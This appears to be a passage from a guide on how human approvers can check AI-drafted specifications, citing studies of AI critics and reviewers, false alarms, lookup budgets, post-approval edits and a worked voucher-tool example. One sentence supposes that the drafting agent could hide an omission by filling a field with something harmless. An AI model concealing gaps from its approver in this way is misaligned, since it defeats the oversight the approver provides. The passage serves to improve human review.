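A separate reviewer can list possible faults and leave the approver to decide which are real. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI-written critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. Summaries are fairly simple to check, but AI has also helped people review legal documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked court filings against a list of legal requirements. An AI assistant that cited passages raised their accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by more than a quarter. There was no evidence that people missed more problems with the assistant.

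An approver can also reject a bad draft for the wrong reason, and Recchia and colleagues point out that most studies of methods for helping approvers find errors don't check for this. If she sends a specification back over a harmless sentence, the drafter may rewrite that sentence and leave the real fault in place.

AI reviewers now find many faults on their own. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), AI critics caught many more of the bugs inserted into code than human contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to 11 AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all 11 together caught 93.

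All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful human reviewer would probably have asked about the missing statement.

The best system cost 30 cents a paper, but it made about 51 comments on each one. An approver who spends a minute on each comment would need most of an hour to sort them. Litvak did not count how many were false positives. For reviews of screen designs, *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) reports false-positive rates of 17% for Gemini and 18% for ChatGPT, compared with 0% to 14% for human inspectors. The AI models often made assumptions about functions that the screenshots didn't show, while the human inspectors sometimes reported personal preferences as faults.

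More AI reviews catch more faults but also raise more false alarms. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had AI models review short programs written by a model from a different company. The defective programs were hard cases because they had passed the tests the reviewers could see.

| Reviews of each program | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
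| Eight, by one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty, by three models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

Suppose that specifications gave the same rates and that 100 of 1,000 drafts were defective. Eight reviews would flag 30 defective drafts and 144 sound ones, and 8.5% of the unflagged drafts would still be defective. Twenty reviews would flag 48 defective drafts and 324 sound ones, leaving 8.3% of the unflagged drafts defective. An approver who rejected every flagged draft would therefore gain little from the extra reviews. They would help only an approver with time to check 198 more flagged drafts to find 18 more defective ones.

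It is less clear whether a drafter and a reviewer from the same company share blind spots. Dong tested a stronger model from the drafter's company, and its catch rate for defective programs was 26 percentage points lower than the outside model's. But it also raised fewer false alarms and ran with different settings. When Dong counted minor objections as well as serious ones, the same-company model caught more defective programs than the outside model (59% compared with 35%), but it also flagged more correct ones. The two models may have differed mainly in how readily they rated faults as serious.

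The more important blind spot may come from the specification itself, because a reviewer can't show that a program breaks a rule the specification doesn't contain. The first three models that Dong tested all missed 57 of the 110 defective programs. Two AI models later examined those 57 and judged that for 44 of them the specification had not settled what the program should do.

An AI reviewer therefore needs something to compare the draft with, such as company policy or records of past losses. Instructions also help. When Dong told the reviewer to look for what the visible tests did not cover, it flagged 25 of 56 defective programs instead of 10, though it may also have flagged more correct ones. Neither change would necessarily have helped the refund manager, because the custom of asking a supervisor was not in any document, although one of the supervisors could have told her about it in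 a minute.

### Where to spend the approver's time

Cutting the number of approvals gives people more time for each but does not always reduce errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had an AI model check financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure. The model caught about a third of the errors with one lookup in the original accounts and all of them with nine.

Suppose an approver has time for nine lookups and has nine drafts, each with one error. One lookup per draft catches about three errors in total, while nine lookups in a single draft catch only the one error there. If human approvers work in a similar way, concentrating on one draft is better only if its error would do more than four times as much harm as each of the other errors. In practice, the advantage of spreading the lookups out would be smaller, because a person needs time to understand each draft before she can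 check it.

A company should stop requiring approval where a mistake would do little harm or be easy to undo, and spend the time on the few drafts that could do serious damage. The refund shop, for example, would let the agent choose the colour of a button without asking, but examine every rule about moving money.

The draft's layout also matters. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), Gathani, Zeng and colleagues had AI models turn business questions into interactive charts. When the models wrote the code directly, the charts looked plausible but misrepresented up to 58% of users' stated constraints, depending on the model. The researchers then had models first write a short specification with separate fields for elements such as objective, scope and constraints. Each error now fell within a particular field,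 and targeted repairs raised the share of correct specifications from 52% to 80%.

Unlike the researchers, an approver does not have the right answers in front of her, but named fields may still help her notice an omission. A list of twelve requirements looks complete without a limit on refunds, whereas an empty field called "Limits" prompts her to ask what the limits are. The drafter could hide the omission by filling the field with something harmless.

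A small edit made after approval can have large effects. Changing "30 days after purchase" to "30 days after delivery" alters one word in a document of perhaps 1,000, and an approver who has to reread all of it may miss the change. She should see the old and new wording side by side, with an example whose outcome has changed, such as an order that arrived two weeks late. If the edit affects who gets money, how much or when, she should have to approve the document again.

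Approved examples make this easier because they can be reused after the text changes. When a user revises a request in PICK, the tool applies all her earlier judgments to the new expressions. The shop could likewise rerun its approved refund cases after every edit and ask the manager to review the edit if any result differs. This would not catch an edit that affects only cases nobody had approved, so new features would still need review.

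The approver of a rubric should see trial answers and their scores before she settles the criteria, because seeing them is likely to change her criteria (criteria drift). In the fever example, she would see an answer with an invented dose score higher than an accurate one. Twenty trial answers are almost certain to include a fault that affects a quarter of answers, but have only about a one-in-three chance of including one that affects 2%. They also can't show faults that the model develops later in training.

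### Ten requirements for a voucher tool

Suppose the online shop now wants to compensate customers for late deliveries, and its AI agent drafts these requirements:

1. Every night, the tool looks for orders that arrived late.
2. An order is late if it arrives more than three days after the promised date.
3. The tool gives the customer a voucher for 10% of the order's value.
4. No voucher is worth less than $5.
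5. Each order earns at most one voucher.
6. The tool emails the voucher to the address on the order.
7. The voucher expires after six months.
8. The customer can spend it on any product.
9. The tool records every voucher in the accounts.
10. Customer service can look up any voucher.

Item 7 is wrong because the shop promises twelve months on its website. Item 2 is ambiguous because "three days" could mean calendar days or working days. The list also omits returned orders, so a customer could buy $2,000 of furniture, receive a $200 voucher for late delivery, return the furniture and keep the voucher.

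The times below are rough estimates, and the judgments follow from how each method works, since nobody has tested the methods together.

| Method | Six months instead of twelve | Meaning of "three days" | Returned orders | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write expected terms and fears before reading | Likely, if she remembers the promise | Unlikely | Possible | 5 minutes |
| Judge ten cases on which candidate programs disagree | Unlikely | Likely | Only if the programs treat returns differently | 5 minutes |
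| Change the details of a correct case | Unlikely | Possible | Likely, if one change is a return | 5 minutes |
| Sort comments from an AI reviewer that has the website's terms | Likely | Likely | Possible | 10 minutes |
| Ask the clerk who handles returns | Possible | Possible | Likely | 10 minutes |

The manager should write her list before reading the draft, so that the draft doesn't shape what she thinks about. An order promised for Thursday that arrives the following Tuesday is a useful test of the ambiguity. It is five calendar days late but only three working days late, so programs based on different readings of item 2 will give different results for the voucher. But they will all print the same wrong expiry date, so she will notice that error only if she happens to look at the date.

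Checking the corrected lines takes another five minutes, bringing the total to 40 minutes. If her time and the clerk's cost $60 an hour, that is $40 per draft. Suppose one draft in ten has a fault that would cost the shop $2,000. The extra work pays for itself if it raises her catch rate by at least 20 percentage points over a plain reading. A seeded-defect audit could test whether it does. If a fault would cost only $100, even catching every one would save only $10 a draft on average, and she would do better to read the list once and sign.
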